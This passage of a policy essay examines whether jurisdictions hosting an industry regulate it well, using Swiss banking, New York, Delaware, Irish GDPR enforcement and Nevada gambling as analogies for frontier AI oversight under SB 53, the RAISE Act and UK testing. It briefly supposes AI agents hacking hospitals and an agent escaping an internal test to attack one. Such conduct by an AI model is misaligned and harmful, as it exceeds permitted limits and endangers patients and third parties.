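Fear of a rescue bill is still the best explanation for why Switzerland has held out against pressure. The government says it wants to protect taxpayers, and it proposed the new rules two years after Credit Suisse failed. The risk of a rescue also weakens a bank's threat to leave, because the host would no longer have to fund the rescue if the bank left. Suppose a bank pays $1 billion a year in tax and has a 1% chance each year of needing a rescue that would cost its host $60 billion. The expected cost of the rescue is $600 million a year, so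 the host would lose only $400 million a year if the bank left. If the chance were 2%, the expected cost would be $1.2 billion a year, and the host would be better off without the bank.

Senator Elizabeth Warren raised the risk to the United States in a December 2025 letter to Kelleher. She wrote that UBS seemed to be "actively shopping for a new home country" and asked whether he would expect American taxpayers to rescue it. She also noted that UBS would be the sixth-largest bank in the United States (Senate Banking Committee, 2025).

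However, Switzerland's new strictness is mostly meant to protect Switzerland. The extra equity would stop losses in New York or London from bringing down the parent bank in Zurich. Foreign customers would also benefit, because a stronger parent is less likely to fail. But the rule would not have helped Mozambique, because a bank with plenty of equity can still arrange a corrupt loan.

### New York and Standard Chartered

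New York's Department of Financial Services, which the state created in 2011, licenses the New York branches of many foreign banks. In August 2012 it accused Standard Chartered, a London bank, of hiding about $250 billion of transactions for Iranian clients over nearly a decade. Iran was under American sanctions, and the department alleged that the bank's staff had stripped payment messages of details that would have revealed the Iranian connection. The department called Standard Chartered a "rogue institution" and threatened to revoke its license.

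The announcement surprised federal agencies, which were still investigating the bank. Standard Chartered said that less than $14 million of the transactions had broken the rules, but eight days later it agreed to pay New York $340 million and accept an outside monitor. It could not simply leave New York, because it needed its branch there to process dollar payments for customers in Asia, Africa and the Middle East. In December it paid federal agencies and the Manhattan district attorney another $327 million.

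A state regulator less than a year old had moved faster than the federal government and collected slightly more money. Breaking sanctions on Iran mainly undermines national foreign policy, so New York was not protecting its own residents. Under the share-of-harm model, the state should have had little interest in the case.

One objection is that Standard Chartered was a foreign bank. Its head office and most of its senior staff were in London, so New York risked few jobs by acting against it. Some British politicians suspected that New York was trying to take business from London. New York also kept the $340 million. In the model's terms, K was negative because enforcing the rules made money for the state, and a host is willing to protect outsiders when it profits from doing so.

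The department's later record does not show whether it would have been as tough on a large local bank. It took $2.24 billion from the French bank BNP Paribas in 2014 for breaking sanctions, and $50 million from Goldman Sachs the following year over an employee's use of confidential regulatory documents, but the offenses were too different for a fair comparison. The department also had less power over JPMorgan Chase and Citibank, because they have national charters and the federal government is their main supervisor.

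New York has put its AI oversight office in the same department. The state hosts none of the leading AI developers, so its officials may find it as easy to be firm with OpenAI as with a London bank. But the maximum fines are low, so they have little financial reason to be firm.

### Which AI harms the host would feel

The AI equivalent of a bank failure at home would be the financial collapse of a large developer. California would immediately lose income tax and jobs. But fear of a collapse gives an AI host a different incentive from a banking host. Switzerland can reduce the danger by making UBS hold more equity, so fear of a failure pushes it toward stricter rules. California has no duty to rescue OpenAI, but it has to fear a fall in AI share prices, which gives it a reason to regulate leniently.

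Voters notice some other harms at home, even though most of the victims live elsewhere. Californian parents can see what a chatbot does to their own children, and Californian programmers know when they have lost their jobs. A law that protects Californians from a chatbot may, through the California effect, also protect people in Ohio.

Outsiders have most reason to doubt that California will protect them when a model harms third parties. These are the harms most like Credit Suisse's loans to Mozambique. An AI agent might hack hospitals abroad, or a criminal might use a model to defraud pensioners in Norway. If such attacks caused $500 million of damage a year, spread evenly across the world's population, Californians would suffer about $2.5 million of it. Most of the attacks would also be too small to count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

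The largest disasters are different, because even a small share of the loss is large. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone uses an AI model to start a pandemic that kills 1% of the people in every country. It would kill about 395,000 Californians, so the state's expected loss is 395 deaths a year. American agencies typically value preventing one death at about $13 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, halving the risk would be worth more than $2.5 billion a year to Californians alone. Even if California cared only about its own residents, it should accept quite expensive rules to prevent such a disaster. But it would have to believe the risk was real, and British officials did not believe in the risk of a failure like RBS's until it happened.

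California also could not get rid of these risks by letting a developer leave. If UBS moved to New York, much of the cost of rescuing it would move too. But if OpenAI moved to Texas, California would lose the tax revenue, and the company's AI agents could hack into a hospital in Fresno as easily as before.

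## Whether hosting produces expertise

British officials had good reason to fear the failure of a bank like RBS, but hardly any of them expected it. A host that understood its industry better might not make that mistake. The case for expecting a host to have this expertise runs as follows:

1. People who understand the technology live in the host jurisdiction, so its government can hire or consult them.
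2. Its officials deal with the companies every day and hear about problems early.
3. It handles more cases than other governments do, and learns from them.
4. It will therefore regulate the industry better than an outsider could.

Delaware's specialist courts are the best support for the argument that hosting produces expertise. But shareholders bring cases to those courts, and their lawyers collect the evidence. A safety regulator often has to discover for itself that something has gone wrong.

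The argument also conflates technical skill, access to private information and independence. Technical skill means being able to tell from the evidence whether a model is dangerous. Access means getting that evidence, such as the logs of a company's internal tests. Independence means being free to act on that evidence even when doing so would hurt the company or cost the state money.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an unreleased model has a dangerous fault and the host has an 80% chance of getting the evidence, a 25% chance of understanding it and a 50% chance of then acting. Multiplied together, these give a 10% chance that the host does something about the fault. Better engineers might raise the chance of understanding to 75%, and the overall chance to 30%. But if the host were so worried about its budget that it would act only 5% of the time, the overall chance would be only 3%,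 even with the better engineers. A regulator that is very weak in one respect therefore gains little from being strong in the others.

Being close to the companies did not help California foresee a major change in how AI works. In August 2024 the legislature, less than a hundred miles from OpenAI's offices, passed SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. About two weeks later OpenAI released o1, which solved harder problems by spending longer on each question. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) points out that the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, a smaller version that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Legislators were nearby, but few people outside OpenAI knew the details of what it was building.

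The local supply of talent is an advantage, but hiring from it is expensive. A researcher who could inspect models for the state can usually earn far more by building them in the same city. California has many such researchers within reach, but it has to outbid some of the richest companies in the world to hire them.

### California's offices under SB 53

SB 53 divides the work among several existing offices. The Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with wildfires, earthquakes and floods, receives incident reports and summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of their models. The attorney general enforces the law. From 2027, the Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", and the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on incidents without naming the companies.

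The law created no specialist AI regulator and set no staffing level for this work. It also charges developers no fees, so the state will have to pay any experts it hires from its ordinary budget, which is heading for a deficit.

Even deciding which companies are above the law's computing threshold takes technical skill. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a regulator would have to decide, for example, how to count the computing used to generate artificial training data, or a training run that fails halfway and has to be restarted from an earlier point. A company close to the threshold could choose whichever method of counting kept it below.

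A New York agency could settle such questions by issuing a regulation. DWT notes that California's emergency office lacks that power. If developers sent the California office risk summaries too vague to be useful, it could ask them for more detail, but the legislature would probably have to pass a law to create a new general requirement.

The attorney general's office has investigators, subpoenas and long experience of suing large companies. It can hire expert witnesses once it has a case, although it accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide some of the information it requested. But litigation is slow, and the shutdown power that Newsom's advisers recommended in November 2026 would require a decision within hours or days. To decide that quickly, the state would need staff of its own who already understood the model.

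SB 53 also calls for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that researchers outside the companies could use. The cluster could eventually increase the supply of independent experts, but only if the legislature funds it.

### New York's new office

New York's oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), has a remit beyond frontier models. According to the National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026), Governor Hochul planned for it to oversee the state's AI and digital technology laws generally. The local industry group Tech:NYC (2026) welcomed the plan as "forward-thinking".

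The department already knew something about frontier AI from the banks and insurers it supervises. Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* describes how it wrote to them in May 2026 about models that could make it faster and easier to find and exploit software flaws. New York gained this knowledge by hosting companies that AI might be used to attack, and could have gained it without hosting any of the leading developers.

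DIGIT has had little time to prepare. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the appointment of its deputy director, Marc Gilman, on September 21, just over three months before enforcement begins. Gilman had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company in Santa Barbara, California. So New York recruited from the host state's industry, though not from a frontier developer, and Gilman also teaches at Fordham Law School in New York.

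On November 17 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in James's office, will lead the unit and that it is still hiring. Gilman and Phillips are both lawyers, so they can tell whether a company has filed a risk assessment, but they will need scientists to judge how well the company tested whether its model could help with biological weapons.

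Some of those scientists might come from a new AI research center at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). The state has backed it with $55 million, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). SUNY wants it to be the country's only public academic center for basic technical research into the safety, security and transparency of AI. Training researchers takes years, so the center will not help DIGIT much in January.

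DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, using its modest power under the law to decide what form developers' ownership statements must take. The office's broader power to make rules "as needed" will matter more. It could, for example, specify how much detail a developer's quarterly risk summary must contain.

New York receives much the same written information from developers as California does, and it gets incident reports sooner. Its law also allows DIGIT to pass reports to other governments. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests sending them through a platform that financial regulators already use. If New York did this, a state with no AI companies could read the same reports.

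The public will see much less, because the New York State Senate's text exempts incident reports and internal risk assessments from the state's freedom of information law. From January 2028, DIGIT must publish a yearly report that combines the incidents and removes the companies' names. That report may contain very little, since few events count as critical incidents. DIGIT can also use it to recommend changes to the law, and those recommendations may be its most useful part.

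California still has an advantage with whistleblowers. New York Attorney General Letitia James's office has publicized a portal where technology workers can report dangerous AI development, but the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 cover reports to that state's attorney general and not to New York's. A San Francisco engineer who wrote to James would have to rely on more general laws protecting people who report lawbreaking.

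### Who pays for the experts

New York's charge on large developers could fund a strong team of specialists without taking money from schools or hospitals. If the state hired 30 specialists at a total cost of $400,000 each per year, it would spend $12 million a year. Split equally among five developers, that would be $2.4 million each, about 0.012% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion.

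Legislatures often fail to pay for expertise even when they want it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of the federal Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on advanced chips. Both parties supported the controls, but Congress underfunded the bureau, which was working with outdated computer systems. An office that bills the industry is less exposed to this problem.

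When a compulsory charge on developers funds the regulator, a developer that refuses to pay can face a penalty. But every additional inspector raises the companies' costs, so they have a reason to lobby for a small office. Staff may also hope to work for the companies later, whoever pays their salaries now. A compulsory charge still seems safer than relying on a state budget that depends on AI share prices, as California does.

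### What Britain learned without hosting OpenAI

The UK AI Security Institute is the strongest evidence that a government can become expert in a company based elsewhere. Britain set it up in 2023, building on a task force with £100 million of initial funding. It has advertised technical jobs there at up to about £145,000 a year, well above normal civil service pay.

In 2024 OpenAI let the institute and its American counterpart test o1, a kind of model that SB 1047 did not account for, before releasing the full version that December. The two institutes measured how well it could hack, help with biological research and write software, and published the results.

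Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a state office to run tests like these. The table compares the three governments' arrangements.

| | California | New York | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main offices | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | DIGIT; attorney general | AI Security Institute |
| Source of money | State budget | Charge on large developers for DIGIT | National budget |
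| Tests models itself | Not required | Not required | Yes |
| Main source of information | Reports required by law; subpoenas | Reports required by law; subpoenas | Agreements with developers |
| Power to penalize developers | Yes, through the courts | Yes | None |

Britain is an imperfect counterexample because it hosts Google DeepMind and the institute can recruit from London's large community of AI researchers. In 2024 the institute also announced an office in San Francisco to be closer to the American companies. Proximity evidently has some value, but a foreign government can get much of it by opening an office nearby.

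The institute's weakness is that its access to models depends largely on developers' agreement. At a summit at Bletchley Park in late 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported the following April that several had not yet given the institute that access. Access later improved, but a company that disliked a finding could allow less time for the next test or refuse it.

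Britain also wants investment from the companies it tests. In July 2025 it signed an agreement with OpenAI that covered cooperation with the institute and possible investment in British data centers. A good test of the institute's independence would be whether it would publish a report contradicting a developer a few days before a major release.

### What California's own experts advised

California relied mostly on experts at Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, to write Governor Newsom's 2025 report on frontier AI, so the state did benefit from having them nearby. But the report advised the state to "trust but verify", meaning that developers should disclose what they know and outsiders should check it. It did not recommend relying on California's closeness to the companies.

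The report took its main lessons from tobacco and oil. Tobacco companies publicly encouraged doubt that smoking was harmful, even though their own research had confirmed it. Bommasani and colleagues also cite a finding that ExxonMobil's scientists predicted global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. In both industries, the companies had the expertise, and the public suffered because nobody outside could make them share it or check what they said.

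AI developers were not very open either. The report cites a 2024 index of how much major developers disclosed. Their average scores were 34% for training data, 31% for how they reduced risks and 15% for the effects of their models in use.

A developer can also disclose only what it has found out. The report therefore recommended using many more outside evaluators, who would outnumber a company's own testers and have more varied backgrounds. Evaluators without a contract with the developer would also be more independent. However, companies' terms of use often forbid such research. In 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection for people who test AI models in good faith, but SB 53 did not provide it.

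The report also called for public disclosure of how long evaluators had with a model, whether the developer paid them and what they were free to publish. It cited Epoch AI, a research institute that built a difficult mathematics benchmark with funding from OpenAI. OpenAI had access to most of the problems, and Epoch disclosed the funding only around the time OpenAI announced an impressive score for its o3 model. The score may have been legitimate, but readers needed to know about the funding to judge it.

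The report suggested that states could use the equipment and expertise of federal AI institutions for standardized tests. This suggestion came from the leading host's own advisers, which implies that hosting had not yet given the state enough expertise of its own.

### Private certifiers

Dean Ball, who later joined the White House's science and technology office, would leave most of the checking to private organizations. His proposal in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* would work like this:

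1. A government commission licenses private certifiers that have technical skill and are independent of the industry.
2. A developer may choose a certifier, which sets safety standards and audits the developer every year.
3. A certified developer gains protection from lawsuits by people whom its users harm by misusing its models.
4. It loses that protection if it breaks the certifier's standards or behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.
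5. If a certifier is negligent, the commission can revoke its license, and all the developers it certified lose their protection.

The protection would not cover a developer's own use of its models. If an AI agent escaped from an internal test and attacked a hospital, the hospital could still sue. Consumer protection law would still apply, so the scheme would not block a case like the one Florida brought against OpenAI. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, proposed a similar system but did not pass that year.

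Ball thinks private certifiers would adopt new technology faster than a government agency and compete to find better methods, including using AI to inspect AI. He acknowledges that, by most accounts, the British and American governments have hired good people for their AI institutes.

Certifiers could repeat the failures of the credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and could switch agencies if they disliked a rating. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Government rules had made the ratings more valuable, because many institutions could hold only highly rated securities. Under Ball's scheme, protection from lawsuits would also make a certificate valuable, and developers could choose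 the certifier they found easiest to satisfy.

Ball replies that developers would avoid a lax certifier because another client's misconduct could cost them their own protection. Suppose protection is worth $200 million a year to a developer, and a lax certifier would save it $20 million a year. The developer should choose a strict certifier only if the lax one has more than a 10% chance each year of losing its license. The commission might struggle to make revocation that likely. If carelessness doubled the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 2%, a careless certifier would still have about an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one, compared with 90% for a careful certifier, so a clean record would be very weak evidence of care. The commission would have to find negligence through its own audits, which would require much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to bring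 in from outside.

Revocation could also become too drastic to use. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after its conviction for obstructing an investigation into Enron, leaving four large firms to audit most big companies. When KPMG admitted in 2005 that it had sold fraudulent tax shelters, prosecutors agreed not to try the firm, and many observers thought the prosecutors feared losing another auditor. If three of the largest AI developers used the same certifier, a commission might be just as reluctant to revoke that certifier's license.

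Other safeguards could help. Ball suggests requiring certifiers' staff to sell their shares in AI companies, limiting how many staff come from the industry, and keeping recent industry employees off certifiers' boards. He also expects philanthropists to be willing to fund certifiers, which would make certifiers less dependent on developers' fees.

The most promising remedy is probably to stop companies from choosing their own auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. In a two-year experiment there, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories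 then polluted less.

A state could do the same with AI developers, and New York already collects money from them in a way that could pay for it. But judging whether a model might help someone make a weapon is much harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, so repeat checks would be more difficult and more open to dispute. The companies might also fight the change. In 2010 the U.S. Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to some new securities, but the final law only ordered a study of the idea.

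Ball designed his scheme so that a state could adopt it, but he would prefer that Congress adopt it. A national scheme would give developers one set of rules, and he thinks the federal government has the most relevant expertise for deciding which certifiers to trust.

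## What a higher authority adds or takes away

A host may regulate its leading industry more firmly if a higher government can overrule it or take over its powers. The higher government answers to more of the people at risk, and a company cannot escape it by moving to another state. But a higher government can also stop a host from being strict.

### Washington as Delaware's rival

In *Delaware's Competition* (2003), the Harvard law professor Mark Roe argued that Delaware's main rival is the federal government, not another state. Congress can replace any part of state company law, so "that which persists in Delaware is that which the federal authorities tolerate." He thought this made it impossible to settle the argument over whether states race to the top or the bottom, because if Delaware's law is good, the reason could be competition from other states or fear of Congress.

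Roe (2005), in *Delaware's Politics*, explained how that fear might work. Managers and shareholders together control Delaware's charter revenue, so the state listens to them. Unions, pensioners and consumers have little influence there but a good deal in Congress. If Delaware gave managers everything they wanted, shareholders could complain to Congress and find allies there. Managers therefore have reason to accept less. Both groups usually prefer to settle matters in Delaware, where they don't have to share the gains with others.

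Congress has sometimes taken over, as in these three cases that Roe describes:

- **Monopolies.** From 1889 New Jersey, and later Delaware, made it easier to combine rival businesses under one company. Federal antitrust law eventually broke up Standard Oil, but not until 1911.
- **Foreign bribery.** A bribe that wins a contract abroad can be good for managers and shareholders, so Delaware had little reason to object. Congress banned such bribes in 1977, partly because they could damage foreign policy.
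- **Accounting scandals.** After Enron and WorldCom collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 took over some questions that states had usually decided. One section stops executives from selling their shares at times when employees cannot sell theirs. Its supporters included a local electricians' union.

The mere threat of federal intervention may have restrained Delaware in the 1980s, when it was considering a law against hostile takeovers. Some lawyers who represented managers argued for a mild version because they feared that a strong one would provoke Congress into chartering companies itself.

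Outsiders can take only limited comfort from this record. The owners of the great monopolies profited for about two decades before federal law restrained them. Roe admits that his theory is hard to test and that federal pressure might not improve state law. If Congress usually acts after a scandal, a state may work harder at looking tough than at writing good rules. He wondered whether Delaware's trial over a $125 million payment to a former Disney executive was partly a show for Washington. A federal threat also does little when the people in charge in Washington don't mind what the state is doing. In 2025 Delaware passed SB 21, which made it harder for shareholders to sue, and Congress did not step in.

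Roe's work on Delaware raises a further difficulty for California. He points out that Delaware need not lose any charter fees when Congress takes over a subject, because no other state can then offer companies a better rule. He thinks Delaware should worry mainly about losing so much authority to Congress that its charters stop being worth paying for. In *Does Delaware Compete?*, Roe (2007) thought that was quite unlikely, but saw a substantial partial takeover as a real possibility.

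California has even less to lose from a federal takeover, since its revenue from AI comes from taxing people who work there. Suppose a safety rule would cost the state $60 million a year and save its residents $23 million, for a net cost of $37 million. If refusing the rule raised the chance of a takeover by ten percentage points, the state would adopt it only if it expected a takeover to cost more than $370 million a year. Losing the power to write AI safety rules would cost it almost no tax revenue. Nevada faced a very different threat in the 1950s, when Congress nearly imposed a tax that would have ended its casinos' table games.

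### Ireland's fines before and after review

Ireland offers better evidence because outsiders can see what it wanted to do and what happened after other governments intervened. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all run their European businesses from Ireland. In 2023 corporation tax made up more than a quarter of the country's tax revenue. Ten companies, mostly American technology and drug firms, paid about half of that corporation tax, or roughly an eighth of all tax revenue.

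The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018. When a case affects people in several countries, the regulator in the country where the company is established leads the investigation, as EUbusiness explains. For most of the largest technology companies, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. OpenAI also set up its European base in Dublin, so the commission now leads cross-border cases involving ChatGPT.

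The commission cannot simply decide a case by itself:

1. It investigates and sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned.
2. They have four weeks to object, and must explain what is wrong with the draft and how it would put people's rights at risk.
3. If Ireland rejects the objections, the European Data Protection Board, which consists mainly of the national regulators, votes on them. A decision normally needs a two-thirds majority.
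4. Ireland must then issue a final decision that follows the board's.

The table shows four cases in which the board overruled Ireland. The WhatsApp figures come from Hunton Privacy Blog's *Irish Commissioner Fines WhatsApp €225 Million for GDPR Violations* (2021), and the figures for Facebook and Instagram advertising come from Irish Legal News' *Facebook and Instagram fined €390m over GDPR breaches*. The figures for Facebook's data transfers come from the Data Protection Commission (2023).

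| Case | Final decision | Fine Ireland proposed | Fine imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp: telling people how it used their data | September 2021 | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook: personalized advertising | January 2023 | Up to €36 million | €210 million |
| Instagram: personalized advertising | January 2023 | Up to €23 million | €180 million |
| Facebook: sending data to the United States | May 2023 | None | €1.2 billion |

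Ireland proposed fines totaling at most €109 million for three services owned by Meta. The final fines came to about €1.8 billion, nearly 17 times as much.

The other regulators objected to the Instagram draft mostly because they thought the fine was too small to deter (European Data Protection Board, 2023). The Germans calculated that it was about 0.03% of Meta's yearly revenue and less than 1% of the legal maximum. The Dutch said Meta would earn the money back "in a few hours". France had fined Google €50 million in 2019 for a similar offense, counting only French users, while Ireland was proposing less than half as much for users all over Europe. Norway noted that Meta had already set aside €1 billion for such penalties. Ireland replied that the fine was meaningful and would attract a lot of publicity.

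Part of the increase came from a disagreement about the law. Ireland had accepted Meta's argument that its contract with users allowed the company to use their data for personalized advertising. The board rejected that argument, so the final fines covered an additional violation.

Ireland was also strict in some respects. In the data transfer case, it proposed ordering Facebook to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States, which could have hurt the company more than a fine. None of the 47 regulators consulted objected to the order, and only four demanded a fine as well. Ireland argued against a fine even though its own treasury would have received the money. It may have feared annoying a large taxpayer, or it may have thought that stopping the transfers was enough.

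Then, in July 2023, before the deadline for stopping the transfers, the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved a new legal basis for sending data to American companies, so Facebook never had to stop. The authorities above Ireland made one part of its decision much harsher and another part unnecessary.

### Why the other regulators could be stricter

A regulator in Norway or the Netherlands risks few local jobs by fining Meta. The EU procedure also weakens any threat by Meta to leave Ireland. If Meta moved its European head office to Amsterdam, the Dutch regulator would lead its cases, but other national regulators could still object and the European Data Protection Board could still raise its fines. Meta could escape the board only by leaving the European market.

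Regulators outside Ireland may also be too harsh, since they lose little if a company cuts jobs in Dublin. The board's decisions are therefore good evidence that Ireland was milder than its neighbors, but they cannot prove that €225 million was the right fine for WhatsApp.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, reports in *EU Big Tech enforcement reaches crisis point ahead of 5-year anniversary* (2023) that by May 2023 the board had overruled 67% of Ireland's decisions in EU-level investigations. It also counted only eight finished decisions in big investigations in five years. The other regulators could not object until Ireland had written a draft decision, so a host that wants to protect a company can do a lot for it by working slowly. The complaints about Facebook and Instagram advertising arrived on the day the GDPR took effect, and the final decisions came more than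 four and a half years later.

The board had also told Ireland to open a new investigation into how Facebook and Instagram used people's data. Ireland went to court, arguing that the board could not order it to conduct an "open-ended and speculative investigation". It brought three such cases and lost them all, RTÉ reports. In January 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the board may require new investigations and new rulings (The Irish Times' *European court dismisses Irish watchdog's case against EU data board* (2025)). That gives the other regulators some power over what Ireland investigates, but only after Ireland has produced a draft.

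The EU has since passed a law to speed up cross-border GDPR enforcement. McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* attributes much of the delay to differences between countries' procedures. Under the 2025 political agreement, regulators would have 15 months to finish an investigation, and up to 12 more in complex cases (Eubelius' *New European GDPR procedural rules for cross-border cases on the way*). The deadlines cover only cases that begin after April 2, 2027, according to Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*. The law will also create a shared electronic file, which could help other regulators find grounds for an objection (European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules relating to the enforcement*).

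Companies have also gained a way to appeal, because the EU's highest court ruled in February 2026 that WhatsApp could challenge the board's decision directly in the EU's courts. The ruling (Court of Justice of the European Union, *GDPR*, 2026) sent the case back to the General Court, which had refused to hear it and now has to decide whether WhatsApp broke the law. Ireland had opened its investigation of WhatsApp in December 2018.

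Being overruled may have made Ireland stricter. In 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million over access to Europeans' data from China, more than ten times the highest fine it had first proposed for WhatsApp. The Data Protection Commission reported that no other regulator objected to its draft decision. But TikTok had a Chinese owner, and few European politicians would have minded a large fine in such a case. Proposing an equally large fine against an American company, and drawing no objections, would be better evidence that Ireland had changed.

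### Floors and ceilings

In the United States, the effect of a federal AI law on a host state would depend on whether it set a floor or a ceiling. A floor is a minimum standard that states can exceed. A ceiling uses preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, to block stricter state rules.

A minimum standard set by a higher authority makes it easier for a host to be strict. Suppose moving from San Francisco to Texas would cost a developer the equivalent of $400 million a year, and California's rules for laboratories in the state cost it $450 million a year, so it should leave. If a federal law imposed duties accounting for $300 million of that $450 million nationwide, moving would save the developer only $150 million a year, and it should stay. California could then add rules costing up to another $250 million a year before the developer would save money by leaving.

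A federal ceiling takes the decision away from the host state. If the federal rule is good and federal officials enforce it, people outside California no longer need to worry about the state's budget. If the rule is weak, nobody can strengthen it until Congress acts again.

Mortgage lending before the 2008 financial crisis shows how a federal ceiling on state rules can fail. In 2002 Georgia passed a law against abusive home loans. The federal office that charters national banks ruled that the law did not apply to those banks, and in 2004 it exempted them from most state lending rules. The office lived on fees from the banks it supervised, and banks could choose between a national and a state charter, so it had some of the same incentive as Delaware to attract charters with lenient rules. Congress narrowed the exemption in 2010.

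A federal minimum standard that states are free to exceed may not last. For decades federal law let California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country if it got federal permission. In June 2025 Congress and President Trump cancelled several of those permissions.

### The federal campaign against state AI laws

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December President Trump signed an executive order that, according to CSIS, created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and proposed restricting federal money for states with "onerous" ones.

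An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The task force would have to persuade a judge that the law violated the Constitution or conflicted with a federal statute, and Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI that a state law could conflict with. The order did not stop New York and Illinois from completing their frontier AI laws in 2026. Threatening to withhold federal money could work better on a state that needs it, but California gets far more from taxing AI workers than it would probably lose.

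The White House then asked Congress to preempt existing and future state AI laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes its main terms:

- For three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. They could still regulate how people use them.
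- California would lose its law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of a law on labeling AI-generated content.
- Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards.
- Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish safety frameworks much like those SB 53 requires.
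- Penalties could reach $1 million a day.

The federal penalties would improve on SB 53, which allows $1 million per violation, because a developer that broke a rule for 60 days could owe $60 million. If every state's attorney general could enforce the federal standards, Florida could sue a San Francisco company that California preferred not to sue. That would add enforcers with no stake in the company's success, as in Europe.

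The draft would take away the wrong powers, though, if the aim is to use hosts well. A host's main advantage is in regulating how a company builds a model, and the draft would freeze that power.

Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn today's floor into "a federal ceiling". AI could also change a lot during the three-year freeze. If a new danger appeared a month after the law passed, states might be unable to respond until the freeze ended, unless the danger fell under the rules on use. The FRONTIER Act, another federal bill, would set a floor, and its sponsors revised it in November 2026 to preserve stricter state rules.

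### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress that month. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse. Its own bills will need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects this requirement to favor light rules because the administration has said it wants them. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the elections could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

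Smith also notes that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote. Investors may have had several reasons to sell, but if they feared stricter federal rules, California has a motive to oppose such rules, even though they would remove the threat of companies moving to Texas. The state is well placed to oppose them because it elects 52 of the 435 members of the House. Ireland, by comparison, has one vote among the 27 member states on the EU's data protection board. Eight of California's members of Congress lobbied against SB 1047 in 2024.

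### Nevada and the prediction markets

Federal power can also override a host that wants to be strict. Kalshi is an exchange that sells contracts on future events. A contract might pay $1 if a certain team wins on Sunday and nothing if it loses, which looks much like a bet. But Kalshi is licensed by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that supervises trading in contracts on things such as wheat and oil, and argues that only the CFTC may regulate it.

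In March 2025 Nevada's Gaming Control Board ordered Kalshi to stop offering sports contracts in the state. Kalshi sued, and a federal judge in Las Vegas blocked the order the next month. In November the same judge changed course and ruled that the sports contracts were outside the CFTC's exclusive authority. Federal judges in other states had also disagreed with one another, with one in New Jersey siding with Kalshi and one in Maryland siding with the state. In February 2026 the CFTC's chairman took the exchanges' side in the appeals.

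The dispute affects both of Nevada's reasons for regulating gambling. If gamblers lose $100 million to the state's licensed bookmakers, Nevada collects $6.75 million in tax, but it collects no gambling tax when they trade on Kalshi instead. Nevada also doesn't investigate the exchange's owners or keep out people in the Black Book. Kalshi accepts customers at 18, while Nevada's casinos require them to be 21. A federal regulator could impose similar safeguards, but the CFTC is a small agency with little experience of gambling.

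Nevada was also protecting its casinos from a competitor, so its objections were not purely about safety. Even so, the dispute shows how a higher authority can create a new kind of exit, in which part of the Strip's business could move to a different regulator without physically relocating. In November 2025 FanDuel gave up its Nevada license and DraftKings withdrew its applications for one, as both companies prepared to enter the prediction business.

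AI developers could do the same if Congress exempted them from state law in return for joining a mild federal program. OpenAI made a similar request in 2025, when it asked California to accept the EU's voluntary code in place of the state's own rules.

### When the host is the United States

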